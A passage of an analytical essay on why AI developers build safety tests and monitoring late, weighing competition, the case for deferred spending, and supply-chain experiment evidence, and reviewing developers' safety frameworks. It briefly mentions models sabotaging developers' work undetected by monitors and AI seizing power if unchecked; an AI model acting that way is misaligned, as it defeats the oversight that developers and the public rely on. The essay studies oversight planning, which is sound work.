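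Counting rivals is a less useful test, because models differ on how the number of rivals affects risk. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms make the race riskier. But in an earlier model by one of the same economists, from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), rivals can be most reckless when there are only two. The gain from taking slightly more risk in that model is proportional to $(N-1)/N^2$, which is 1/4 for two players, 2/9 for three and 3/16 for four. The gain shrinks because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more players.

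### Developers who harm themselves by being late

One objection is that starting late also hurts the developer itself. It may have to shelve a finished model that it can't show to be safe, or an incident may drive away its customers. Suppose that in the two-firm example, starting late could also force the developer to hold its model back for three months, which would cost it $300 million in sales. Since starting late gains it only $70 million, a 24% chance of such a delay would be enough to make it start on time.

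Competition can encourage care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety is hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make firms release AI too early, but that firms may also delay release to learn from a rival's experience.

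Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models the objection mathematically, with two firms choosing how fast to advance. A disaster becomes possible whenever the leader's technology gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If profits would grow by 4% a year when both firms race and by 2% when both keep pace with the threshold, both are better off keeping pace once racing carries the equivalent of a constant disaster risk of more than 2% a year.

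But firms may not cooperate even if both would be better off doing so. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, firms that care only about profit pace themselves without any government rule. In between, both outcomes are stable, so two firms can get stuck racing although both would prefer not to. AI developers also use models internally before releasing them, and restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until release, because each can build up a lead before the other responds.

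The usual reply to the objection is that self-inflicted harm deters a company only if it outweighs the whole competitive gain, and a large prize can justify a lot of risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game in which unsafe choices endanger only the company that makes them. In each round, a company advances 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. The leader at the end wins a prize, and companies that tie share it. Unsafe choices add to a company's risk of losing everything it has earned, including the prize.

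Suppose the prize is much larger than the payments during the race. Two safe companies tie and each get half. A company that plays unsafely against a safe rival gets the whole prize unless it suffers the setback, so it can expect to win more by taking the risk if the chance of a setback is below 50%.

A developer also has some control over whether it has to shelve a model. If only its own safety framework is stopping a release, it can lower the standard or accept weaker evidence. The expected loss from being late is then smaller than it seems, unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer insists on the tests.

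The objection probably matters more for some dangers than for others. A model that deletes customers' files costs its developer sales within days, whereas a test for a rare catastrophe may never earn the developer anything, even if the test is well worth having. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that leading companies neglect research into catastrophic risks, and it cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. If competition makes developers wait, we should expect them to be on time with tests for faults that customers notice and late with tests for rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people. If managers simply overlook delays, we should expect both kinds of test to be late, as long as they take equally long to build.

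## The view that later spending can be the better plan

A developer who had no rivals and understood lead times perfectly might still put off safety work, because the same money can buy more safety later. Researchers can study a dangerous model much better once it exists. Stronger models can do part of the safety work, and tests built closer to when they are needed are less likely to be out of date.

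### Why later work can buy more

The philosopher Toby Ord, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the general case for waiting in 2014. He argued that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it, a problem he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that the danger came from something else, or that later tools would have made the work far easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately "could have less than a tenth the expected value of doing it later."

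Ord was looking 25 to 35 years ahead, and a developer preparing for next year's model can foresee much more. But even nine months ahead, people writing a test have to guess what will be hard for a model they have never seen.

The case for waiting is stronger if AI can do the safety work. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites Dario Amodei's view that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more on AI for safety work as their models improve. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) explains that this could favour late spending because, once an AI can do a job, a developer can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without recruiting anyone.

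Suppose the developer needs a set of tests in month 20, and people would take nine months to build them. It expects to have a model in month 12 that could build them in one month at a tenth of the cost. Waiting for that model looks sensible but is risky, because people would have to start by month 11 to finish on time, before the developer knows whether the model is good enough. If the developer waits and the model isn't good enough, the tests won't be ready in month 20.

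The developer also has to be able to trust the model's work. According to Cotra, checking everything will slow the work down, but not doing so may give AI systems enough control to seize power. People have to develop ways of relying on AI safely before they hand over the work, so they can't put off that part of safety research until AI can do it.

### What has to start early anyway

Ord didn't recommend putting everything off. Training people, recruiting more and finding out which problems matter all bring benefits for longer if done early. Money and general skills also remain useful if the danger differs from what people expected. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for writing a particular test than for recruiting and training the team that will write it.

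Ord also noted that some research has to happen in sequence, just as builders have to finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this point, and thought examples from business suggested that such work needs a couple of years' notice at most. A couple of years is still a long time for a developer that releases a new model every few months.

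Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that uncertainty about dates is another reason to start early. If advanced AI comes soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so one more person's work makes a bigger difference. Cotton-Barratt compared the value $v$ of a little extra work for two cases, AI arriving within 20 years ($S$, for soon) and AI arriving in the 50 years after that ($L$, for later):

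$$\frac{v_S}{v_L} = \frac{p_S}{p_L} \times \frac{n_S}{n_L} \times \frac{r_L}{r_S}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of each case, $n$ is how relevant today's work will be to it, and $r$ is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. The median guesses of a few researchers at the same institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. On those guesses, extra work on early arrival was about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on late arrival, although early arrival was much less likely.

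The result is easily reversed. The guesses for the last ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 would make work on later arrival about twice as valuable as work on early arrival. A second model, in which work done today attracts more work in future, also favoured later arrival, by about half. But a developer that doesn't know whether a dangerous ability will appear in six months or two years has a similar reason to prepare for six months first, because it will still have time to prepare for the later date.

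*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models charitable funders, whose savings grow if they wait and whose research can lose relevance as AI methods change. Both features favour waiting, yet in the best plans funders mostly spent between 5% and 35% of their money each year, compared with at most 3% in practice. In another donor model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended rate never exceeded 5% a year, even if advanced AI was close. These percentages depend heavily on guesses about factors such as diminishing returns, so a developer can't use them to decide how much to spend.

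Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", a period just before advanced AI arrives when funders know it is coming and can spend what they have saved. Perhaps surprisingly, funders in the model also spent more before the alarm than they did without one. The alarm helped a lot, so Cook and Corlouer stressed the need to recognise the moment and plan for what follows. Without a plan, a late surge in spending may not be possible. Forethought expects that if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, people trying to make AI safe will probably not have managed to spend most of their money effectively by then, because new projects and researchers take time to get going.

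### Safety knowledge as a stock

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives the fullest mathematical answer to the question of timing. Unlike race models, Gan's model has only one laboratory, which divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost all mental work. At full speed, getting from the first point to the second takes 18 months.

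Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, $S$. The hazard, $\lambda$, is the monthly chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI, if they haven't already:

$$\lambda = \left(h + k\dot F\right)e^{-S}$$

$F$ is the capability of the best AI model, and $\dot F$ is the speed at which it improves. $h$ is the hazard from having such a model in use, and $k\dot F$ is the hazard from moving to a stronger one. Each 0.69 units of knowledge halves all later hazard, and in the basic version of the mathematical model this knowledge never goes out of date.

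At full speed, the laboratory gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. With this split, half of the learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so raising the share from 5% to 100% makes learning about safety only 2.7 times as fast.

A late surge in safety spending can take a long time to work. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a limit on hazard of roughly 1% a month. Without safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times that limit. Even if the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, it would need 17 months to bring the hazard down to the limit.

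### Why the best plan spends early

Suppose the laboratory keeps half of its computing power for capability research, so every stronger model arrives on the same date as before. It takes any extra computing power for safety from customers, who can lose no more than a fixed amount of service in total. Gan's argument for spending early then has four steps:

1. Knowledge gained today reduces all the danger still to come. In the first month that is nearly all of the danger, while in the last month it is only what remains of that month.
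2. Taking 1% of computing power away from customers costs them more as time passes, because the laboratory has more computing power and runs better models on it.
3. In the best plan, the last unit of service that customers give up must reduce risk equally at every date. Otherwise the laboratory could lower the risk at no extra cost by moving some safety work to a date when it does more good.
4. Since the benefit of safety work falls over time and its cost to customers rises, the laboratory should give safety the most computing power relative to customers at the start, and then gradually less.

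The table below compares four plans. The middle columns show the factor by which safety knowledge lowers the hazard, calculated with Gan's formula for that knowledge.

| Plan | Safety share of computing power | Hazard reduction by month 12 | Hazard reduction by month 18 | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 2.8 times | 4.7 times | 75% |
| Constant extra spending | 14.8% | 4.1 times | 8.2 times | 58% |
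| Early extra spending | 25.8% for about 12 months, then 5% | 5.4 times | 9.1 times | 52% |
| Late extra spending | 5% for about 12 months, then 21.4% | 2.8 times | 6.2 times | Between 58% and 75% |

Each of the last three plans takes away 11.5% of the service customers would have received over the 18 months. Gan didn't test the late plan, but its results follow from the same formulas. It produces less knowledge because more than half of the value of customers' service falls in the last six months, when taking computing power from them reduces that value the most. Gan's best plan of this kind changes the safety share in 12 stages. It starts with more than a third of computing power in safety research, returns to 5% around month 15, and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51%.

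These probabilities are assumptions, not estimates. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability to 40%, a figure also based on that group's judgment. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the 12-stage plan lowers it to about 14%.

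Also, "early" here means early in the period that begins once AI can automate software engineering. Someone could accept the whole argument and still wait until then to spend heavily.

The laboratory could also take computing power from capability research. Stronger models would then arrive later, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow but delays better service. This option lowers the risk of Gan's 12-stage plan by less than one percentage point. It matters more if capability research uses over 64% of computing power. Gan finds that some of the computing power for extra safety work should then come from capability research. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, although that share includes free users and internal use.

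### When waiting wins

Waiting can still be better if safety research becomes productive quickly enough. Let $s$ and $i$ be the shares of computing power for safety and customers. In Gan's best plan, their ratio changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{s}{i} = 2\left[\frac{\dot\sigma}{\sigma} - \frac{\lambda}{A} - \left(\frac{G}{2} - r\right) - \frac{\mu\dot F}{2}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets, $\sigma$, is the growth rate of safety productivity. The laboratory should shift toward safety over time only if $\sigma$ exceeds the other three terms combined. $A$ is the hazard still to come, so $\lambda/A$ is the rate at which the remaining danger runs out. $G$ is the growth rate of computing power, and $r$ is the monthly discount rate, which makes later services count slightly less. The last term reflects improvements in the models that customers use.

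With Gan's figures, $G/2 - r$ is about 5.5% a month. The productivity of safety research would have to grow faster than that, doubling in about a year or less, before waiting could be better. Even that growth wouldn't be enough, because the other two terms also favour early spending. For example, if the danger were the same every month, $\lambda/A$ would be one divided by the number of months left, or about 6% with 18 months left and 33% with three. If productivity rises steadily with model capability, it has to grow more than 3.16-fold over the whole period for waiting to be better, so the threefold rise Gan tested never reverses the result.

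But people who favour waiting often expect productivity to jump suddenly when researchers can study the dangerous system. On the day of a jump, productivity grows faster than any monthly threshold, so the best plan would raise safety spending then and reduce it afterwards. In the table's example, safety research would have to become about two and a half times as productive in month 12 for the late plan to catch up with the early one by month 18, and people would still have had less protection in the meantime. A jump of that size is possible, but nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

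Gan's result also depends on modelling assumptions. In the model, losing a unit of service is equally bad at every date, apart from discounting. If customers valued extra service less as they got more of it, taking computing power from them later would harm them less. Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the final AI model arrives. If it continued, safety knowledge would stay useful for longer, and the best plan would reduce safety spending more slowly.

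Learning depends on the share of computing power devoted to safety, not the amount. If the amount mattered too, a 5% share would produce more learning each month as total computing power grew. That could cancel the effect of growing computing power in the formula, but the shrinking danger and improving models would still favour early spending.

The assumption that knowledge lasts is less sound for tests. A control method may work on several generations of models, but a test can become useless within months. Gan's argument is therefore stronger for research and training than for building a particular set of tests.

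Another reason to wait is to find out how well safety research works before deciding how much to spend. Gan compared constant shares chosen with and without this knowledge, in ten versions of the model where safety research doesn't speed up capability. Choosing without it raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points. When safety research might also speed up capability, the increase was much larger, up to 5.9 points at the table's budget if customers can use all the computing power that capability research eventually frees. None of the versions included Ord's worry that researchers might be working on the wrong danger.

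### Returns to oversight research

A developer that saves its money for a late surge is also betting that the surge will work. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) examine a world in which AI does all the research. A fixed share of the AI works on oversight (ways to align, control and monitor AI), and the rest works on capability. Better AI speeds up both kinds of research.

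In each kind of research, doubling the workforce multiplies the speed of research by $2^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the returns to labour (not the hazard in Gan's model). A second parameter, $\beta$, measures how quickly the remaining problems get harder. If $\lambda - \beta$ is lower for oversight than for capability, oversight eventually falls further and further behind, whatever fixed share of the research it gets, but if it is higher, oversight eventually pulls ahead.

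For capability research, Li and colleagues use $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, a difference of 0.39. If oversight research has the same $\beta$ but a $\lambda$ of 1.20, its difference is only 0.19, and it falls behind in the long run whether it has 5% or 50% of the AI workforce. If oversight instead has the same $\lambda$ and $\beta$ as capability research, raising its share of the workforce from 5% to 20% makes it almost nine times as strong relative to capability in the long run.

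A larger budget can still help when returns are low. The result describes what happens as capability approaches infinity, which no real laboratory will reach, and a larger share can keep oversight adequate for longer as capability grows. Li and colleagues say their model doesn't show that fixed safety spending is useless. They also caution that the ratio of oversight to capability may be a poor measure of whether oversight is adequate.

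They recommend measuring the returns to oversight research as well as its budget, which is especially important for a developer that plans to wait. Such a developer could double the team working on one kind of monitor for a few months and see how much faster the work goes. If progress barely speeds up, a large budget later probably won't make up for a late start.

### Telling a reasoned wait from an overlooked delay

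Managers who forgot how long tests take to build can say afterward that they chose to wait. The best evidence that waiting was a real decision is a plan made before the shortage appeared, with a date or trigger for starting the work.

The trigger for spending has to come early enough for the work to be finished in time. Suppose a developer needs new tests by the time models can do tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 hours. If the tests take nine months to build and the length of tasks models can do doubles every 3.6 months, work has to start when models can do tasks of about 28 hours. A plan to start at 100 hours would have a clear trigger but would not allow enough time to build the tests.

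The plan should also give a reason for delay that fits the work being postponed. A developer may have reason to delay writing tests if it hopes stronger models will write better ones, but that is a bad reason to delay training the people who will check those tests, since Ord's argument supports building general skills early. A developer that postpones both for the same reason probably hasn't thought much about timing.

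Preparation for a later surge in spending is harder to fake than a written reason for waiting, because it costs money. A developer that really intends to expand its testing in six months should already be recruiting, reserving computing power and trying out the methods on a small scale. It should also have decided what to do if the stronger models it is waiting for cannot help.

Changes to the plan are also evidence of why managers spend late. When AI progress speeds up, managers who chose to wait should bring the starting date forward. Managers who overlooked the delay have no starting date to move, and those worried about competition may postpone the work again whenever a rival is about to release a model.

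## How AI developers differ from the people in the experiments

A beer game takes about 90 minutes, and few of the players manage a supply chain for a living. Companies have planners, software and years of practice, any of which might remove an error that shows up in a classroom. Researchers who looked for the error in the accounts of real companies found weaker and less uniform results than in the laboratory.

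### Order swings in company accounts

The easiest symptom to look for is a company's orders varying more than its sales. Supply chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect, because small changes in customer demand become large changes in orders to the factory. Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007), in *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested for it in US industry data by comparing the goods flowing into each industry with its sales. Wholesale industries amplified the variation, but retail industries generally didn't, and neither did most manufacturing industries.

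Seasonal sales hide part of the bullwhip effect. A toymaker that sells most of its toys in December can build up stock all year, so its production varies less than its sales. Of the 75 industries in the data, 39 showed the effect in the raw figures, and 61 did after the researchers removed the seasonal pattern.

*Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) examined the accounts of 4,689 individual US companies from 1974 to 2008. About 65% of them amplified swings in demand. The extra variability averaged 15.8% of the variability of demand, though the median was only 6.7%. The average was a third lower after 1994 than before, so companies seem able to reduce the amplification.

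In Sterman's beer game, the variance of orders grew 5.5-fold over the three steps from retailer to factory, or about 76% a step. Quarterly accounts can hide swings that last only a few weeks, so results based on them aren't strictly comparable with the game's. Estimates also depend heavily on the method used. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* linked US suppliers to their major customers and found that variability grew by 90% on average from customer to supplier.

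A company whose orders swing more than its sales may also be doing the right thing. In Bray and Mendelson's model, a company pays both for holding the wrong amount of stock and for uneven production. If the first cost is high enough relative to the second, letting orders swing more than sales can be the cheapest policy. They also found that about 30% of the extra swing came from changes in demand that companies had known about for more than nine months, and that share doesn't look like panic over a surprise.

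Accounts show what a company bought and sold, but not whether its managers had counted the goods already on order, so these studies can't confirm that real managers neglect the supply line. They do suggest that the beer game results alone are not enough reason to expect a company to do ten times worse than a simple rule.

### Shipowners and their competitors

Shipping is closer to building safety capacity, because ships take a long time to build and last for decades. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2013) studied the owners of dry bulk cargo ships, which carry goods such as grain and coal. When earnings were high, owners paid more for second-hand ships and invested heavily in new ones. The larger fleet then pushed earnings back down, so people who bought in good times tended to get poor returns.

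Greenwood and Hanson could explain this pattern only by assuming that shipowners expected changes in demand to last longer than they did, and gave too little weight to the ships that competitors would add in response to the same high earnings.

The second mistake resembles neglect of the supply line, but it concerns competitors' orders rather than the owner's own. Sterman had expected the problem in real firms to lie with competitors' orders. He thought testing this would require research on how timely, noticeable and trustworthy firms' information about outstanding orders is.

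Both of the shipowners' mistakes lead to too many ships. The first was expecting a boom to continue, but it faded. Cotra made the opposite error in early 2026, expecting AI progress to be slower than it turned out to be. An AI developer that extrapolated as confidently as a shipowner would have bought more evaluation capacity.

The second mistake could lead AI developers to build overlapping tests. It could also leave a needed test unbuilt if each developer assumes that METR or a government institute will build it. Shipowners have no similar reason to leave building to others, because they earn nothing from a rival's ship.

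### Players with years of experience

Managers' experience might protect them from the error even if students commonly make it. *Results of Beer Game Trials Played by Natural Resource Managers versus Students* (Turner, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) covers more than ten years of games from two US teaching programmes. Most players at a ranch management institute in Texas were experienced professionals, and most at a South Dakota college were undergraduates.

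The 44 teams with usable records averaged $4,802 in costs, which is 23.5 times the benchmark Sterman used and more than double the average for Sterman's own teams. This difference doesn't show that ranchers play worse than MIT students, because Sterman's average leaves out the games with bad records, which tended to be the most erratic. Turner and colleagues kept more of those games by using a computer model to recalculate costs from players' orders. But even the best quarter of their teams averaged $1,410, about seven times the benchmark.

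The younger players cut their orders more readily when they had too much stock. Only six of the 44 teams were student teams, so this is weak evidence that experience does harm. Turner and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments, in which experience generally made no difference, though in one the experienced group had only a year and a half more experience than the others.

These studies concern people with experience in one job who try a different one. A rancher knows about cattle, which also take years to respond to decisions, but has probably never run a brewery. Someone at an AI developer who has watched several sets of tests become useless has more relevant experience, and none of these studies included anyone comparable. The best reason to expect the error to persist despite relevant experience is that managers from the fishing industry overinvested in Moxnes's simulated fishery,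 a setting they knew well.

### How a developer's situation differs

The table compares the experiments with the position of a manager who has to decide how much testing and monitoring capacity to build.

| Feature | In the experiments | At an AI developer | Likely effect at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Usually a clear score, such as lowest cost | No agreed amount of capacity | More shortages, even if managers understand delays |
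| Change in need | Often one unannounced step | Growth that anyone can follow | Easier to forecast, but worse for those who don't |
| Delay | Mostly fixed by the rules | AI tools may shorten it | Overlooking it does less harm |
| Cost of mistakes | Known prices and quick results | Idle staff are visible, missed dangers often aren't | More shortages and slower learning |
| Decision-makers | One person, or four who may not talk | Teams that can talk but have separate budgets | Could go either way |
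| Practice | Nine four-week waits in a 36-week game | Four nine-month waits in three years | Slower learning |

The most important difference is probably that AI developers have a disputed goal. A beer game player can see a shortage of 20 cases, whereas a developer has to decide what it needs before it can tell whether it is short. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, acknowledges that Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards it will then need. A manager will find it hard to order something nine months ahead if nobody can describe it, and so might build too little despite understanding lead times perfectly.

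METR publishes the trend in time horizons, so managers at an AI developer have a warning that beer game players never got, and a weaker excuse for ignorance. But managers who only react do much worse when demand keeps growing than when it rises once. After a single step in demand, a reactive player who counts outstanding orders eventually catches up. In the earlier doubling example, a manager who did the same stayed at about 15% of need.

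AI developers find out about some mistakes much sooner than others. If a new model passes every test, evaluators learn within days that the tests have become too easy. If a monitor misses a model's sabotage, the developer may find out much later or not at all. We should therefore expect developers to get better at replacing tests that are too easy before they get better at noticing weak monitoring.

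Teams with separate budgets may lose track of each other's work in progress, but they can ask about it, which the rules of the beer game forbid. Open records should also help somewhat, since the swings in Croson and Donohue's games shrank when players could see everyone's stock.

Players saw the results of their orders several times in a single afternoon, and most still didn't learn to account for orders that hadn't arrived yet. A manager who waits nine months for each result has fewer chances to learn. Frequent model releases help a little, since they show how well the current tests are working, but they don't shorten the wait for people recruited last month.

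Sterman granted that managers have more time, better information and better planning tools than beer game players, but pointed out that real information is often late or contradictory and that managers have many other decisions to make. Managers can also cancel orders, which the players can't. Sterman gave the example of the US nuclear power industry in the 1970s, when cancellations could exceed new orders. Being able to cancel makes ordering too much less costly, so it should make a developer more willing to start early.

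### Whether safety frameworks make developers start early

A company can adopt a rule that makes its managers start work on safeguards before the need is obvious, so it doesn't have to rely on their sense of timing. For example, it can test for warning signs well below a dangerous level or set a date for each safeguard.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on Anthropic's website in early December. Several of its thresholds describe what a model can do. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards have to be ready when a model reaches such a threshold, but managers still have to work out when to start building them.

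The threshold for automated AI research is more forward-looking. A model would meet it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if Anthropic observed or expected a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation plausibly a major cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double speed.

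The word "expect" lets a company act without waiting for a model to meet the threshold, and Anthropic has already relied on it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus first warned that it might soon meet this threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic filed an amendment saying it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The system card for its newest model, dated one day earlier, said Anthropic did not think that model met the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain.

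For models that might sabotage their developer's work, the policy recommends that developers start making a safety case when the risk is "merely plausible". The first version can be simple and rely mostly on what the model can't do, which gives a developer some practice before the case becomes difficult to make. But for automated research, the policy states only that adding earlier thresholds with lighter safeguards might be sensible, so in July 2026 those thresholds were still only an idea.

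Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals with target dates, and one of them is the clearest example of planning for a lead time. According to the *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic decided in February 2026 to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027, a little over ten months, and said it was moderately confident of success.

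Anthropic announced that it had finished the work on 6 October, seven and a half months after setting the goal. It said it did the work because it might later face more sophisticated attackers, so it was spending on a need it had forecast. The policy also includes better internal testing of safeguards among the measures planned for the automated research threshold. This measure was ready five weeks before Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold.

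Anthropic assessed its own success, and it can change the roadmap's goals, which are public. The policy also lists harder measures for the same threshold, including ambitious security research and a system that records all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the records for problems. Meeting one goal early is hard to reconcile with the claim that managers at Anthropic generally forget that safety work takes months, but it doesn't show that the other goals were met on time.

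OpenAI's rules focus on the decision to release a model. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a few dangerous abilities, including help with biological and chemical weapons. Fortune (2025) reported that under this version OpenAI would consider releasing a model it judged "high risk" if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework explaining how it would comply with new laws in California and the European Union, but kept the older one as the foundation.

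A rule that applies only to a model's release can leave its earlier use by the developer's staff uncovered. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts graded nine developers, recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before its staff start using a model widely, instead of afterwards. If the panel is right about OpenAI's practice, the company's assessments are late by the definition used here, because oversight has to be ready on the first day anyone uses the model.

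The same index credited Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. The index also found it unclear which body inside the company could stop a release without top executives' agreement, and asked for measurable thresholds. Planners need these as much as critics do, because managers can't tell how far away a vague threshold is and so can't count back nine months to find a starting date.

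### What developers weakened

Until 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) imposed a stricter deadline by publicly committing the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. A developer that takes this commitment seriously has to start work on safeguards on time, because it can't use the model if they are late.

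Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to following the second, more demanding list on its own. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It also promised to follow the industry-wide list where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

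Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. OpenAI had already moved in a similar direction. Fortune reported that the company had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk", but that from April 2025 it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

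By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had counted four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) that had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own when they approached a danger threshold. It graded Anthropic's safety framework B−, OpenAI's C+ and Google DeepMind's C. These grades are the opinions of a panel chosen by the institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June, before the latest version of Anthropic's policy came out.

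The revisions fit the competition explanation better than the other two. A manager who had overlooked how long safeguards take to build would have no reason to write a clause about rivals. But a company can also cite its rivals when the real problem is that it started late and can't meet its own deadline. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know whether the safeguards were on schedule when the company changed the rule.

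In July the Future of Life Institute noted that developers supported a pause only if their competitors stopped too, and that none would promise to go first. But on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company that cared only about its competitive position would be unlikely to do this. Anthropic may hope, however, that rules for everyone will follow, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combined voluntary steps by the company with proposals for legislation.

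A pause gives a developer more time to finish tests that have to be ready by the release date, but it doesn't help with monitoring that should already cover the company's own staff, unless the staff stop using the new models too. We also can't tell from the pause why safety measures needed time to catch up. Managers might have started them too late, or progress might have been faster than anyone planned for.

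### Forecasting errors and automated testing

Cotra forecasts AI progress professionally and works for the organisation that measures it, yet expected time horizons to grow much more slowly than they did. So a manager at an AI developer could easily make the same mistake.

Suppose a manager knows that tests take nine months to build but believes the need for them doubles every six months, when it actually doubles every 3.6 months. The manager plans for the need to grow 2.8-fold by the time the tests are ready, but it grows 5.7-fold. The developer ends up with half of what it needs because the manager underestimated the growth, even though the manager accounted for the delay.

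A shorter lead time would help this manager, though a reminder about lead times would not. If the tests took three months instead of nine, the same wrong forecast would leave the developer with 79% of what it needs. Building tests faster helps even more when a manager doesn't forecast at all. The manager in the earlier example, who ordered only for today's need and counted everything on order, would meet 15% of need with a lead time of nine months, 47% with three months and 69% with one month.

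Automation might therefore help more with late capacity than trying to improve managers' judgement. By Anthropic's account, its new automated system for attacking its own safeguards did at least as well as a programme with hundreds of human participants. Once such a system exists, a developer can presumably test new safeguards without recruiting people each time. But Anthropic announced the system more than seven months after setting the goal, so automation also has a lead time.

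It also had a clear target, finding ways past a particular set of filters. Deciding what to test for seems harder to automate, judging by METR's failed attempt to get useful new evaluations from AI models. The lead time for running known tests could fall to days while inventing new ones still takes several months.

Automation also makes it harder to tell from the outside whether a developer is cutting corners. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, said automation had helped it find "a good balance". The shorter reviews may be as thorough as the earlier ones, or they may leave out checks that only people can do.

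A company could use software for planning as well as testing. Having a computer apply people's own rules consistently wouldn't help much, because it cut costs by only about 5% in the beer game, and Sterman noted that earlier research on inventory decisions in actual firms found a similar benefit. A planning program would have to count all the work in progress and use a forecast of future need, which someone would still have to supply.

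### The missing experiment on developers' staff

No published experiment appears to have had the staff of AI developers play the beer game, solve accumulation problems or manage a simulated team with a long lead time. Sterman's players included senior executives of a major computer company, but he pooled their results with those of students and other executives. They also played in the 1980s, when computer companies faced very different decisions.

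Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask people who plan evaluations to run a simulated testing team for three years. Demand for testing would grow, and new capacity would take nine months to arrive. Each time players ordered capacity, they would write down when they expected it to arrive and how much they would need by then. Half of the players would also face a rival that gained customers whenever the player's release was late.

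If players without a rival wrote down arrival dates that were too early, or kept reordering capacity that was already on its way, they would be making the same error as the people in the laboratory experiments. If their dates were right but their estimates of need were too low, the problem would be poor forecasting. If they did well until a rival appeared, competition would be the better explanation. The main weakness of this test is that players may be more careful than usual if they know researchers are studying their attitude to safety.

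Developers could get some of the same information from their own work. Before starting each new set of tests, a team could record when it expects to finish and how capable it expects models to be by then, and later compare both predictions with what happened. After a few releases, the company would know whether its staff mostly misjudge how long the work takes or how quickly models improve.

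## What the record of testing, hiring and spending shows

AI developers rarely publish what their managers expected when they commissioned a test or advertised a job. Outsiders mostly see dates, totals and the companies' own explanations, so they must compare these with what each theory of late spending predicts. The table includes a fourth possibility, that managers allowed for the lead time but underestimated how fast models would improve.

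| Explanation | When spending starts | What sets it off | What would change it |
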